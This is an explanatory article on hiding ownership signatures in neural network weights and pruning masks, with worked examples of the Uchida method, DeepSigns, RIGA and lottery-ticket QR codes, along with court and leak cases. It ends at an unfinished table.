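# Ownership signatures in neural network weights, and how they differ from watermarks read from outputs

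## Proving that a copied model is yours

An ownership signature is a message, usually a string of zeros and ones, that the owner of a trained neural network hides in its weights (the numbers that make it work) or in the pattern left after deleting some of them. The owner can recover the message from a suspect copy to show where it came from. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) made what they believed to be the first attempt in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, using a small network that sorted photographs into ten categories. Other methods look for a mark in the answers, text or images a network produces. Both approaches exist because a good model is expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy.

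Similar pictures don't prove that a model was copied, since two companies can train separate models to draw in the same style. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, faced this problem in a Chinese court case. On 15 June 2020 it launched an effect that turns a user's face into a comic character in real time. Seven weeks later a company named Yiruike added a very similar effect to its camera app, B612. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan, alleging that Yiruike had taken the model behind the effect, and had to convince the court that the model inside B612 was Douyin's.

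On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin on appeal under unfair-competition law, but did not accept that copyright covered the model. The judges considered how likely Yiruike was to have had access to Douyin's model, how closely the two models' structure and parameters agreed, and whether Yiruike could document its own development work, according to the official case summary translated in China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025). They found the models nearly identical in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, and Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025).

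Yiruike's copying was easy to prove because its model was still internally similar to Douyin's and it had no records to rebut that evidence. A more careful copier would have altered the model first, making the copying harder to prove.

### What there is to copy

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each of ten possible labels. It does this in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own stored numbers, adds up the products and passes the results on. The stored numbers are called weights, or parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers, in which small blocks of weights, called filters, slide across the picture. Each filter produces its own filtered version of the picture, called a channel. A network's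 architecture is the number, type and size of its layers and how they connect.

Training starts from random weights. A program runs examples through the network, computes a loss (a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers), shifts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times. A large network has far more weights than its task needs, so many different settings do the job about equally well. Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, point to this surplus as what lets an owner hide a message in the weights. This surplus also explains why the Beijing comparison was persuasive, since two companies that start from different random numbers end up with different weights, even if they train for the same task on the same data.

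Someone who takes a model will often change it, and some of the changes are ordinary engineering. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, which adapts it to a new job at a fraction of the original cost. Pruning sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, which makes the model cheaper to run. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, so that the model fits on weaker computers. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it. Mensch described it as a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old Mistral model, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. After any of these changes, the copy's weights no longer exactly match the original's.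 Light fine-tuning leaves a close resemblance, but the more a copier changes, the easier it becomes to dismiss the remaining resemblance as coincidence.

### Signature, key and extraction

A signature gives the owner something more specific to look for than a resemblance. The owner picks a message, for example 256 bits that encode a company name, and a key, which is the secret information needed to write the message into the network and read it out. The key typically fixes which layer holds the message and how to compute each bit from that layer's weights. In the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, the key is a table of random numbers. Writing the message into the network is called embedding, and owners usually do it during training by adding a second penalty to the loss. The ordinary penalty grows when the network gives wrong answers, and the added one grows when the key would read wrong bits.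 Training then finds weights that keep both penalties low.

Extraction computes a string of bits from the suspect model's weights and the key. The verifier, who may be the owner or a court-appointed expert, compares this string with the message the owner claims to have embedded and decides whether they match closely enough.

An altered copy may not return every signature bit correctly, so researchers measure the bit error rate, the share of bits that extraction reads wrongly. A rate of 0% is a perfect match. A rate of 50% is no evidence of ownership, because the bits extracted from an unrelated model are effectively random and about half of them will be wrong. (A rate close to 100% would be as unlikely to occur by chance as one close to 0%, because flipping every bit would then recover the message.) When Uchida and colleagues applied a key to a network that carried no signature, 53% of the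 bits came out wrong. For a 256-bit message that is 136 errors, one standard deviation above the 128 expected by chance.

A partial match is stronger evidence when the message is longer. If a verifier accepts any model with at most a quarter of the bits wrong, about one unmarked model in 26 will pass by chance when the signature has 16 bits. With 256 bits, the chance is below one in a trillion. Both figures assume that the owner fixed the key and the message without looking at the suspect model. An owner who could choose them afterwards could make almost any model pass.

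Some marks carry no message, so the verifier learns only whether the mark is present. Li and colleagues call these zero-bit marks, and they call marks that return a readable string multi-bit marks. Zero-bit marks generally survive changes to the model better, but their weak point is the detection threshold. A strict threshold misses more genuine copies, and a loose one wrongly flags more models that aren't copies. A designer can ensure that the mark always shows up in an unaltered copy, but no design reduces the chance of a false alarm to exactly zero. Multi-bit marks are more useful to an owner who hands out many copies, because each customer's copy can carry a different number that identifies the customer if the copy leaks. Customers could try to defeat this by blending their copies into one. DeepMarks, a scheme Li and colleagues describe, uses specially chosen numbers that still identify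 the customers who conspired, up to a group size the owner sets in advance.

### Looking inside, or only asking questions

Reading a signature from a model's weights requires white-box verification, in which the verifier has the suspect model's weights and structure and can also observe the intermediate values it computes. In black-box verification, the verifier only sends inputs to the suspect model and reads its outputs, as any paying user could. A mark that someone can check this way is an output-side watermark. It may be a prearranged odd answer to a secret question, or a statistical pattern in all the text or images the model generates.

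The two kinds of check can work in sequence. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes an owner who first collects evidence of piracy by querying the suspect service, then obtains the weights through law enforcement to read the signature. Without that evidence, the owner may have no grounds for demanding access to the weights. Inspecting the leaked miqu weights required no legal order because they were on a public website.

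### Marks and fingerprints

Signatures and output-side watermarks are added deliberately. A fingerprint, in the older sense, is a trait that a model already has as a by-product of its training, and an investigator can measure it without the owner having prepared anything. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) note in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* that recent authors also use "fingerprint" for marks that an owner plants on purpose. Their paper uses the word for both, calling planted marks "invasive" fingerprints and existing traits "intrinsic" ones. The older sense is clearer because the two kinds fail in different ways.

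Two public accusations relied on traits found in the models rather than signatures planted by their owners. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), posted in July 2025 by a group named HonestAGI, alleged that Huawei had built its language model Pangu Pro MoE on Alibaba's Qwen. The group measured how widely the weights spread in each model's attention layers (the parts that relate the words of a text to one another), then rescaled the results so that models of different sizes could be compared. This gave each model a profile from its first layer to its last, and Pangu's strongly resembled that of Qwen-2.5 14B. According to The Decoder, Huawei replied that it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own chips, and the analysis later disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub.

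The second accusation collapsed within three days. On 1 January 2026 the head of a Korean AI company alleged that a rival, Upstage, had derived its model Solar Open 100B from a Chinese one, GLM-4.5-Air. The evidence was that certain sections of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, a small set of weights that rescale values inside the network, were 96.8% similar. The next day Upstage opened its training records at a livestreamed session. According to Digital Today, these included training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, argued that such parameters look alike in any two models, much as two English dictionaries do. The accuser then apologised for going public before cross-checking, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

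Kim's argument follows from how cosine similarity works. It measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so any two lists of positive, roughly equal numbers score close to 100%, even if they come from unrelated models. A fingerprint is therefore only as reliable as the survey of unrelated models behind it, which somebody has to carry out. A signature with a random key doesn't need such a survey, because an unrelated model can be expected to get about half the bits wrong. This is the main reason to plant a mark instead of searching for an existing trait, but the owner must plant it before the theft.

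### What a signature has to do

Researchers broadly agree on the requirements, although the names vary from paper to paper.

*Fidelity* means that the mark must not make the model worse at its job. When Uchida and colleagues embedded a signature in a finished network without regard to the network's task, its error rate on test images rose from 8.04% to 10.57% at the weakest setting they tried that left every bit readable, and to 13% at a stronger one. Embedding the signature during training avoided this increase.

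*Reliability* means that copies must pass the check and unrelated models must fail it. The LayerNorm comparison was not reliable, because it rated two models 96.8% similar even though, according to Upstage's records, they had separate histories.

*Robustness* means that the mark survives changes to the model, from routine fine-tuning to deliberate attempts at removal. Yan and colleagues altered networks protected by nine published white-box schemes without reducing the networks' performance, and verification afterwards did no better than chance.

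*Capacity* is the number of bits the network can hold. When Li and colleagues used the 2017 method to write 2,048 bits into a layer with only 576 values to write in, 28% of the bits came out wrong before anyone had tampered with the model. Capacity trades off against fidelity and robustness. An owner can make a message more robust by spreading each bit over more weights or by adding error-correcting bits, but both leave room for only a shorter message.

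*Secrecy* means that outsiders should be unable to find, read or change the mark. Uchida and colleagues tried three key designs, and two distorted the marked layer so much that a plain chart of its weights would have revealed that it carried a signature. One of those two produced a conspicuous peak near the value 2.

*Efficiency* means that embedding and extracting the signature should take little computation compared with training the model. In 2017 a very deep image network took several weeks to train, so retraining it to put a different number in each customer's copy would have been impractical.

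For language models, Xu and colleagues keep much the same list, but call fidelity "harmlessness" and secrecy "stealthiness". They extend robustness to cover model merging, which means combining the weights of several models into one. They also ask that a mark triggered by secret inputs stay inactive in ordinary use.

How useful a signature that meets these requirements would be in a real dispute depends on what the owner, the thief and the judge can each do. The owner holds the key, and the thief holds the copy and can change it. The judge decides what each side must hand over and whom to believe.

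## A signature written into the values of the weights

In the 2017 method of Uchida and colleagues, the owner's key is a table of random numbers, called X. The owner also keeps secret which layer the table applies to. *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (Nagai, Uchida and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of the original paper, counts the location as part of the secret because a thief basically has to know where the signature is to overwrite it. Anyone with the table who knows the layer can read the signature with simple arithmetic.

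### Reading the bits

A convolutional layer holds many filters of the same shape. A filter that covers S by S pixels and takes in D channels from the previous layer has M = S × S × D weights. The verifier averages the weights at each position across all the filters, which gives a list w of M numbers. The layer that Uchida and colleagues marked has 64 filters with 576 weights each, so its 36,864 weights are reduced to 576 averages.

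They averaged the filters because filters have no natural order. Anyone can shuffle a layer's filters without changing the network's output, provided they rearrange the next layer's weights to match, and shuffling them doesn't change the average.

The key X has one row of M numbers for each bit of the signature. To read bit j, the verifier multiplies each average by the number in the same position of row j, adds up the products and looks at the sign:

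bⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and bⱼ = 0 otherwise.

Suppose a tiny layer has two filters of four weights each, (0.1, −0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0). Their averages are w = (0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.1). The owner's key for a two-bit signature is:

X₁ = (0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 0.8)

X₂ = (−0.7, 0.4, 1.1, −0.2)

The first sum is 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.39, and the second is −0.14 − 0.04 + 0.33 − 0.02 = 0.13. Both are positive, so the bits read from the layer are 11. To change them to 10, the owner has to push the second sum below zero while keeping the first above zero.

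### Writing the bits during training

The owner does this by adding a term to the training loss:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λR(w)

E₀ is the ordinary loss, R measures the error in the signature read with the key, and λ sets how much R counts. Uchida and colleagues used λ = 0.01.

Training needs a penalty that changes smoothly, and a sign jumps from one value to the other. The method therefore passes each sum through the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With yⱼ = σ(Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ), the penalty is

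R(w) = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)].

For each bit, only one of the two terms is nonzero, and it shrinks towards zero as yⱼ approaches the wanted value. The same formula is used to train a simple one-layer classifier by adjusting its multipliers for fixed inputs. Here the network's own weights take the place of the inputs, and training adjusts them while the multipliers, X, stay fixed.

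The penalty pushes each average wᵢ in proportion to Σⱼ (bⱼ − yⱼ)Xⱼᵢ. In the example, y₁ is 0.60 and should be 1, while y₂ is 0.53 and should be 0. The first bit pushes the third average up, with a key number of 0.3, and the second pushes it down, with a key number of 1.1. The second push is stronger, so the penalty lowers the third average. If training moves all four averages by 0.1 in the direction the penalty favours, w becomes (0.3, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The sums are now 0.61 and −0.11, and the bits read from the layer are 1 and 0. R has fallen from 1.28 to 1.07, and it would keep falling as the sums moved further from zero. The extra distance helps the owner, because a later change to the weights must then be larger to flip a bit.

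### Why the key is random

The key doesn't have to be random. Uchida and colleagues also tried a direct key, which stores each bit in the sign of a single average, and a difference key, which stores it in the gap between two averages. They wrote 256 bits into the same layer with each design.

| Key | What carries each bit | Test error | Penalty left after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signature | – | 8.04% | – |
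| Direct | one average | 8.21% | 0.124 |
| Difference | two averages | 8.37% | 0.062 |
| Random | all 576 averages | 7.97% | 0.0005 |

With the direct key, the sum is a single average, so it can move well away from zero only if that average becomes large. This explains the telltale peak near 2. With a random key, small changes to every average add up. If all 576 averages move by 0.01 in the direction that suits one bit, that bit's sum moves by about 4.6. The 256 bits share the same averages, and the changes they require partly cancel, but a typical shift of less than 0.1 is still enough to bring every sum to 2.

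The same averages can hold all the bits because long rows of random numbers are nearly perpendicular to one another. As Li and colleagues explain in their survey, a change to w that raises one row's sum has little effect on the other sums. *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network* (Li, Tondi and Barni, 2020) compares the method to spread-spectrum marking, an older way of hiding a faint signal across a whole image or recording.

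The message in these experiments was 256 ones. With a random key, this message is no easier to embed than any other, because changing a 1 to a 0 is equivalent to reversing the signs in that row of the key, and the reversed row is just as random. With the direct key the choice does matter, because it pushes all the marked averages to the same side of zero.

### Editing a finished network

An owner might prefer to adjust a finished network's weights without further training. Uchida and colleagues tried this by replacing the ordinary loss with a term that only kept the new weights close to the old ones, ½‖w − w₀‖², where w₀ is the original list of averages. At λ = 1, test error was 8.52% and 32% of the bits were wrong. At λ = 10, every bit was right, but test error rose to 10.57%, as mentioned earlier.

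The replacement term measures how far the weights move, but changes of the same size can do no harm to the network's accuracy or a lot, depending on where the weights move. Only the task loss distinguishes these cases. Ordinary training also lets the rest of the network adjust to the marked layer. Nagai and colleagues compare the failure to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability to do one task while it learns another.

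An owner can add a signature to a trained network by fine-tuning it, as long as the task loss is kept. When Uchida and colleagues fine-tuned the unmarked network on the same images, test error was 7.70% with the signature term and 7.66% without it. When they used the trained network's predictions as targets instead of the correct labels, test error was 7.75% with the signature and 7.86% without. An owner can therefore use fine-tuning to give each customer a copy with a different signature, and a company that hosts models could add signatures on an owner's behalf.

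In *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025), Sangeeth, Nicolazzo and colleagues add a small, secret sequence of numbers directly to the trained weights of one layer, then fine-tune on the original data at a tenth of the earlier learning rate to recover any lost accuracy.

### What the 2017 experiments found

Uchida and colleagues trained a wide residual network, an efficient image-recognition design at the time, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories. They kept 10,000 of the photographs for testing. The marked network misclassified 7.97% of the test photographs and the unmarked one 8.04%. The difference is only seven photographs, so it is fair to conclude that the signature did no measurable harm.

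Nagai and colleagues then continued training without the signature term, and all 256 bits survived. The bits also survived when the network was trained first on Caltech-101, a set of pictures of objects in 101 categories, and then on CIFAR-10. In that case the penalty rose from 0.006 to 0.016, but every sum stayed on the right side of zero. Nagai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes the layers near the input less than those near the output. They recommend marking an early layer, which a new user is also less likely to replace.

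Pruning did little damage to the signature either. When Uchida and colleagues set the smallest 65% of the marked layer's weights to zero, they could still read all 256 bits, and at 80% only 2 were wrong. Small weights contribute little to the averages, so removing them barely changes the sums. For comparison, they cited published pruning results that removed 16% to 65% of the weights in the convolutional layers of one well-known network and 42% to 78% in another. In a rerun by Li and colleagues, zeroing 10% of the layer at random raised test error from 7.97% to 10.23% but left the signature intact, so a thief pruning this way would harm the network's accuracy before damaging the signature.

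These results cover a small image classifier and changes that an ordinary user might make, but not an opponent who writes a second signature over the first. The test datasets have also changed little. In December 2025, Sangeeth and colleagues were still using CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

### How many bits fit

Uchida and colleagues advised owners to keep the signature shorter than the list of averages, w, which means fewer than 576 bits in their marked layer. Each bit places a condition on the same M numbers in w, and they reasoned that having more conditions than numbers would make the problem overdetermined. The limit is this low because the weights are averaged across filters, so adding filters to a layer doesn't lengthen w.

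The limit is less strict than that advice suggests. Nagai and colleagues wrote 1,024 bits into the 576 averages and read them all back correctly. Li and colleagues did the same at the same density in larger layers, with 2,048 bits in 1,152 averages and 4,096 bits in 2,304. Doubling the message length raised the bit error rate to 28% in the smallest layer, as mentioned earlier, and to 26% in the middle one.

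The reason is that each bit only requires a sum on the correct side of zero, which is a much weaker condition than an exact value. With random rows, the weights can usually meet all the conditions at once until there are about twice as many bits as averages. A crowded layer has smaller margins, though. At 1,024 bits, the leftover penalty in the smallest layer was 0.067, about 140 times the figure for 256 bits, and test error was 8.43%. Even so, the 4,096-bit signature that Li and colleagues wrote into the largest layer had no errors after 20 further passes through the training data.

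Li, Tondi and Barni stored more bits by changing how each sum is read. They divided the number line into narrow strips that alternately stand for 0 and 1, so a sum only has to move to the nearest strip for the right bit, however far it is from zero. In the 576-average layer, this rule stored 1,200 bits without error, and at 2,048 bits it got 5% wrong, compared with 28% under the earlier rule. Narrower strips make it easier for a later change to the weights to push a sum into the neighbouring strip, but robustness fell only slightly in their tests.

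### The order of the layer before

Averaging protects the reading only against a shuffle of the marked layer's own filters. Each position within a filter belongs to one incoming channel, which comes from one filter in the layer before. If someone shuffles those earlier filters and rearranges the marked layer to match, the network's outputs stay the same, but the positions inside every filter of the marked layer change places. This reorders the averages too, so the key's values are multiplied by the wrong ones.

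Suppose that in the small example each of the four weights in a filter handles a different incoming channel, and somebody swaps the first two channels. The averages (0.3, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2) become (−0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), the sums become −0.24 and 0.44, and the bits read from the layer change from 10 to 01. Both are now wrong, although the network works exactly as before. Yan and colleagues mention this fragility as a known problem of white-box schemes, and it gives a thief an easy way to attack them.

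### The chance of a false match

With a random key, the chance that an unrelated model matches by luck can be calculated exactly. Uchida and colleagues drew each number in X independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero. For any model whose averages aren't all zero, each sum then also follows a bell curve centred on zero, so it is positive exactly half the time. Because the rows of X are independent, reading T bits is like tossing T fair coins.

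The chance that all T bits agree with the owner's message is therefore 1 in 2ᵀ, which for 256 bits is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. If the verifier accepts up to e wrong bits, the chance is

P = [C(T,0) + C(T,1) + … + C(T,e)] / 2ᵀ,

where C(T,k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits are wrong. Allowing 20% errors in a 256-bit signature means accepting up to 51 wrong bits, and P is then about 2.3 × 10⁻²³, or one in 43 sextillion. An owner who checked a million unrelated models against the same key would still have less than a one in ten quadrillion chance of a single false match.

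All the randomness in this calculation comes from the key, so the owner must draw the key at random and fix both it and the message before seeing the suspect model. Someone who already has the weights can make any message fit by reversing the signs in each row of the key that gives a wrong bit.

In the chaos-based scheme, the secret sequence comes from a short formula with two settings, and the verifier uses a search program to find the settings that best fit the suspect's weights. A good enough search may find a tolerable fit in a model that isn't a copy, so the result is convincing only if the recovered settings match ones the owner recorded beforehand.

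Wang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *RIGA*, formally require the coin-toss property. For any valid key, the chance that a random model yields a random message must be about one divided by the number of possible messages. Their scheme replaces the random key, so they have to establish this property by experiment.

### Other ways to read a signature

Later schemes also add a signature term to the loss but change what the verifier reads, or how. In *DeepSigns* (Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018), the verifier reads the signature from the values a network computes instead of from its weights. The owner chooses one or more of the network's categories and a secret set of training pictures from them, about 1% of the training data in the paper's experiments. The verifier feeds these pictures to the suspect model, records the values at one internal layer and averages them for each category. The verifier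 then uses these averages in place of w, multiplying them by a random table and checking the signs to get the bits, as before.

During training, one extra loss term gathers each category's internal values around a centre, and another pushes the chosen centres to the correct side of zero. A wide residual network carrying 128 bits reached 92.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.42% without a signature. The coin-toss calculation still applies because the table is random, but a match is weaker evidence when the message is shorter. For two smaller networks, Rouhani and colleagues used just 4 bits per category, and an unrelated model matches 4 bits by luck one time in 16.

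RIGA replaces the table X with a small neural network, the reader, which takes the marked layer's weights as input and outputs the signature. Uchida and colleagues had suggested using a reader with several layers to get past the capacity limit. Wang and Kerschbaum train the reader together with the model it protects, and in their tests it returned either 256 bits or a colour logo of 128 by 128 pixels. The marked networks' accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the unmarked networks' accuracy in recognising digits, classifying faces by gender and judging whether food reviews were positive.

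The extra capacity comes partly from the reader, which has its own trainable weights. The reader could therefore learn to output the logo for any weights it received. Wang and Kerschbaum prevent this by also training it on the weights of unmarked networks paired with random messages, for which they trained 500 unmarked networks per task. Training that many networks is practical for a digit classifier but not for a large language model.

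They also tested the reader on a second network, which was trained in the same way on the same data and carried the same logo, but was paired with a different reader. The first reader recovered only a blur in which the logo was barely recognisable, if at all. This is encouraging, but it doesn't provide a probability of a false match to compare with the one for a random key.

RIGA also makes the signature harder to detect. In 2017 the random key had seemed to leave no trace, because a chart of the marked layer's weights looked ordinary. Wang and Kerschbaum trained a detector on 1,024 marked and 1,024 unmarked digit classifiers, and it distinguished them with more than 90% accuracy for the 2017 method, DeepSigns and their own reader. They then trained a second network to spot marked weights while training the protected model to evade it. With this change, their detector's accuracy rarely exceeded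 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Liu, Weng and Zhu (2021), in *Watermarking Deep Neural Networks with Greedy Residuals*, use no secret table and rely on a few important weights. According to Yan and colleagues, the verifier averages neighbouring weights in the layer, arranges the results in rows and keeps only the values largest in magnitude in each row. The sign of each row's average then gives one bit. Changing few weights limits the harm to the network, and Liu and colleagues argue that important weights also hold up better under attack because they carry much of what the model has learned.

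Because there is no secret table, a forger cannot claim ownership by inventing a key, which Liu and colleagues count as a strength. The probability of a chance match then depends on the message being random. If the owner fixed a random 256-bit message in advance, an unrelated model still has only a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching it exactly.

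## A signature written into the pattern of removed weights

An owner can also hide a message in the choice of which weights to remove. Pruning yields a sparsity mask, an array with a 1 for each weight that was kept and a 0 for each that was removed. A thief probably wants a pruned network to stay small, so the mask should outlast the exact values of the surviving weights. *You are caught stealing my winning lottery ticket!* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) writes a QR code into the mask. *Structural Watermarking to Deep Neural Networks via Network Channel Pruning* (Zhao, Yao and colleagues, 2021) writes bits into the number of channels removed from each layer.

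### Why a good mask is expensive

Engineers usually prune a network after training it. If they give the pruned network new random weights and train it from the start, it generally learns more slowly than the full network and ends up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found an exception and hypothesized that a network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained on its own from those weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. They call this subnetwork a winning ticket because its connections happened to draw good starting values.

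To find one, they save the random starting weights, train the network, remove the smallest weights and reset the remaining ones to their saved values. They then retrain the smaller network with the mask held fixed, so the removed weights stay at zero. A digit classifier cut to 21% of its weights reached its best validation loss 2.5 times faster from the saved values than from new random ones, and was half a percentage point more accurate.

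Pruning can remove all the unwanted weights at once, but Frankle and Carbin found smaller working tickets by repeating the cycle and removing a few weights each time. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, 0.8ⁿ of the original weights are left after n rounds, which is 11% after 10 rounds and 1.8% after 18. Each round is a full training run and the method needs 15 or more of them, so they kept to small image datasets.

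Chen and colleagues remove 20% of the remaining weights per round until accuracy falls short of the full network's, then undo that round and continue with cuts of 10%, 5% and finally 1%. (The paper gives the last rate as 10%, but its figures for the remaining weights are consistent only with 1%.) They call the result an extreme ticket. Its accuracy is within one percentage point of the full network's, and removing another 1% of its weights puts it outside that margin.

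| Network and dataset | Pruning rounds | Weights kept | Full network | Ticket | Ticket with signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 15 | 19.4% | 91.67% | 91.66% | 91.37% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 17 | 19.9% | 66.36% | 66.39% | 66.14% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 27 | 1.2% | 93.67% | 93.60% | 93.56% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 17 | 2.3% | 72.44% | 72.59% | 72.35% |

Both networks are image classifiers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories. Despite its name, ResNet-18 is much larger than the other network, so it can lose far more of its weights. Each training run took 182 passes through the data, so fifteen rounds took 2,730, not counting the rounds that the search undid.

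Chen and colleagues propose three ways to protect a ticket, which takes a lot of computation to find. The owner can keep part of the mask secret, write a signature into the mask, or combine that signature with a trigger set.

### Holding back part of the mask

An owner can protect an untrained ticket, meaning the mask together with its starting weights, by keeping part of the mask secret. The owner moves a small share of the surviving positions into a separate key mask and distributes the rest. Paying customers combine the two parts before training. Without the key mask, the network trains to a lower accuracy. Chen and colleagues tried several rules for choosing which positions to hold back, including taking the largest weights and picking at random, and found little difference between them.

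The largest test used ResNet-50, a bigger classifier, and ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs. Withholding 5% of the surviving positions lowered accuracy after training from 75.97% to 72.88%. A thief could fill the gaps with random connections before training, which raised accuracy to 74.57%. VGG-16, an older network, dropped from 93.10% to 88.63% on CIFAR-10 without its key mask, and random connections raised it to 91.96%. In both cases, a thief willing to lose a little over one point of accuracy could do without the key mask. But on the two CIFAR datasets, random connections didn't help ResNet-50 and sometimes made it worse.

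This scheme works more like a lock than a signature, because the key mask carries no message. If a customer joins the two parts and leaks the complete mask, nothing in it shows which customer leaked it. Every customer must also store the key mask safely, which Chen and colleagues count as a drawback.

### Writing a QR code into the mask

The second scheme protects a trained ticket and requires nothing from the customer. The owner first turns a short string, such as a company name, into a QR code, whose dark and light squares translate directly into ones and zeros. The owner then removes the large, regular markings that help a camera locate the code, because they would also help a thief find it, and restores them when reading the code.

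Chen and colleagues chose QR codes because they are small and have built-in error correction. The smallest has 21 by 21 squares, and the strongest setting can repair damage to about 30% of the code. At that setting, the smallest code holds only seven ordinary characters, so a longer message, such as the nine-character "signature" used in their tests, needs a larger code or weaker error correction.

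The mask of a convolutional layer has too many dimensions to hold a two-dimensional image, so the owner reduces it to a grid with a row for each filter and a column for each incoming channel. Each square represents one kernel, the small patch of weights, usually 3 by 3, that a filter applies to one channel. The square is 1 if any weight in the kernel survived pruning and 0 if none did.

The owner then slides the code across the grid of each layer, counts how many squares agree at each position, and writes the code over the region that matches best. Chen and colleagues prefer layers near the input, where pruning removes a smaller share of the weights and a thief's later pruning is less likely to reach the code. The owner then resets the surviving weights to their values after the third pass through the training data and trains the network with the altered mask.

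Take a layer with four filters and four incoming channels. Its grid has 16 squares, and the rows, one for each filter, are 1011, 0110, 1101 and 0011. The message is a 3-by-3 pattern with rows 101, 010 and 111. It fits on the grid in four places. In the top left corner the grid reads 101, 011 and 110, which agrees with the pattern on seven of the nine squares. The other places agree on five, four and three. The owner therefore chooses the top left corner and changes two squares:

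| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 |
| Filter 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 |
| Filter 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The owner turns a 1 into a 0 by removing every weight left in that kernel, and a 0 into a 1 by restoring weights at random positions in the kernel. After training, a verifier rebuilds the grid from the nonzero weights, cuts out the top left corner and reads 101, 010 and 111.

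Searching for the best position saves less work in a real network than in this example. About half the squares in a QR code are 1, so any unrelated grid matches the code on about half its squares. Picking the best of several thousand positions raises this to perhaps 60%. Embedding a code therefore means changing about two in five squares in the region and relying on later training to repair the damage.

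Training did repair it. ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.66% to 91.37%, a difference of 29 of the 10,000 test photographs, and the other three combinations in the table above lost 0.04 to 0.25 points. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once. In another test, what appears to be the same marked network starts at 91.53%, so chance may account for much of these small differences.

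The extraction program published with *NO stealing LTH* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) takes a short key, made up of the name of the marked layer and the row and column where the QR code starts (2 and 3 in the example). As with the 2017 key, the owner has to choose these details before any dispute and keep them secret.

### Adding a trigger set

The third scheme also allows a black-box check. It keeps the QR code and trains the network to give prearranged answers to a set of abstract pictures. The marked ResNet-20 gave the prearranged answer to 91% of these pictures on CIFAR-10 and 90% on CIFAR-100, compared with 16% and 0% for tickets trained without them. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 0.2 and 0.97 points.

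Chen and colleagues also tested whether this black-box check would survive fine-tuning, by training the CIFAR-10 version on CIFAR-100 and the CIFAR-100 version on CIFAR-10. They report the networks' accuracy on the new task, 61.59% and 88.21% respectively, but not how many trigger pictures still produced the arranged answer. Both accuracies are well below what a ticket found for that dataset achieves, and they conclude that the attack isn't worth making. But a thief might have good reasons to move a model to a new task even if it is less accurate there.

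### What fine-tuning does to the zeros

The argument that a thief can't remove the mask signature has two parts, and both are weaker than they look. The first is that fine-tuning changes the values of the surviving weights but leaves the zeros alone. The second is that an extreme ticket can't lose any more weights without becoming useless.

Chen and colleagues don't test their claim about fine-tuning on the QR code. It is true only if the person doing the fine-tuning enforces the mask, for example by setting the removed weights back to zero after every step. A removed weight is a weight whose value is zero. In ordinary training, each step changes a weight by an amount that depends on the value arriving through that connection, the error signal coming back and the learning rate, but not on the weight's own value. If the arriving value is 2, the error signal is −0.5 and the learning rate is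 0.1, a weight of zero becomes 0.1 after a single step.

A thief who trains the stolen weights with ordinary software, without a mask, therefore loses most of the zeros almost at once. The owner can still recover the signature, because the revived weights start out tiny and the owner can cut everything below a threshold before reading the grid. Longer training or a higher learning rate would gradually make the revived weights harder to distinguish from the original ones, but nobody appears to have measured how long this takes.

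Whether a thief would drop the mask depends on how useful the sparsity is. Scattered zeros reduce storage, but Frankle and Carbin point out that networks pruned this way aren't optimised for modern libraries or hardware. On an ordinary graphics processor, the thief may lose very little speed by letting the zeros fill in.

### How much more pruning a ticket can take

Chen and colleagues did test the claim about pruning. They removed the smallest remaining weights from trained tickets and tried to read the code.

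| Weights removed | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Code | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
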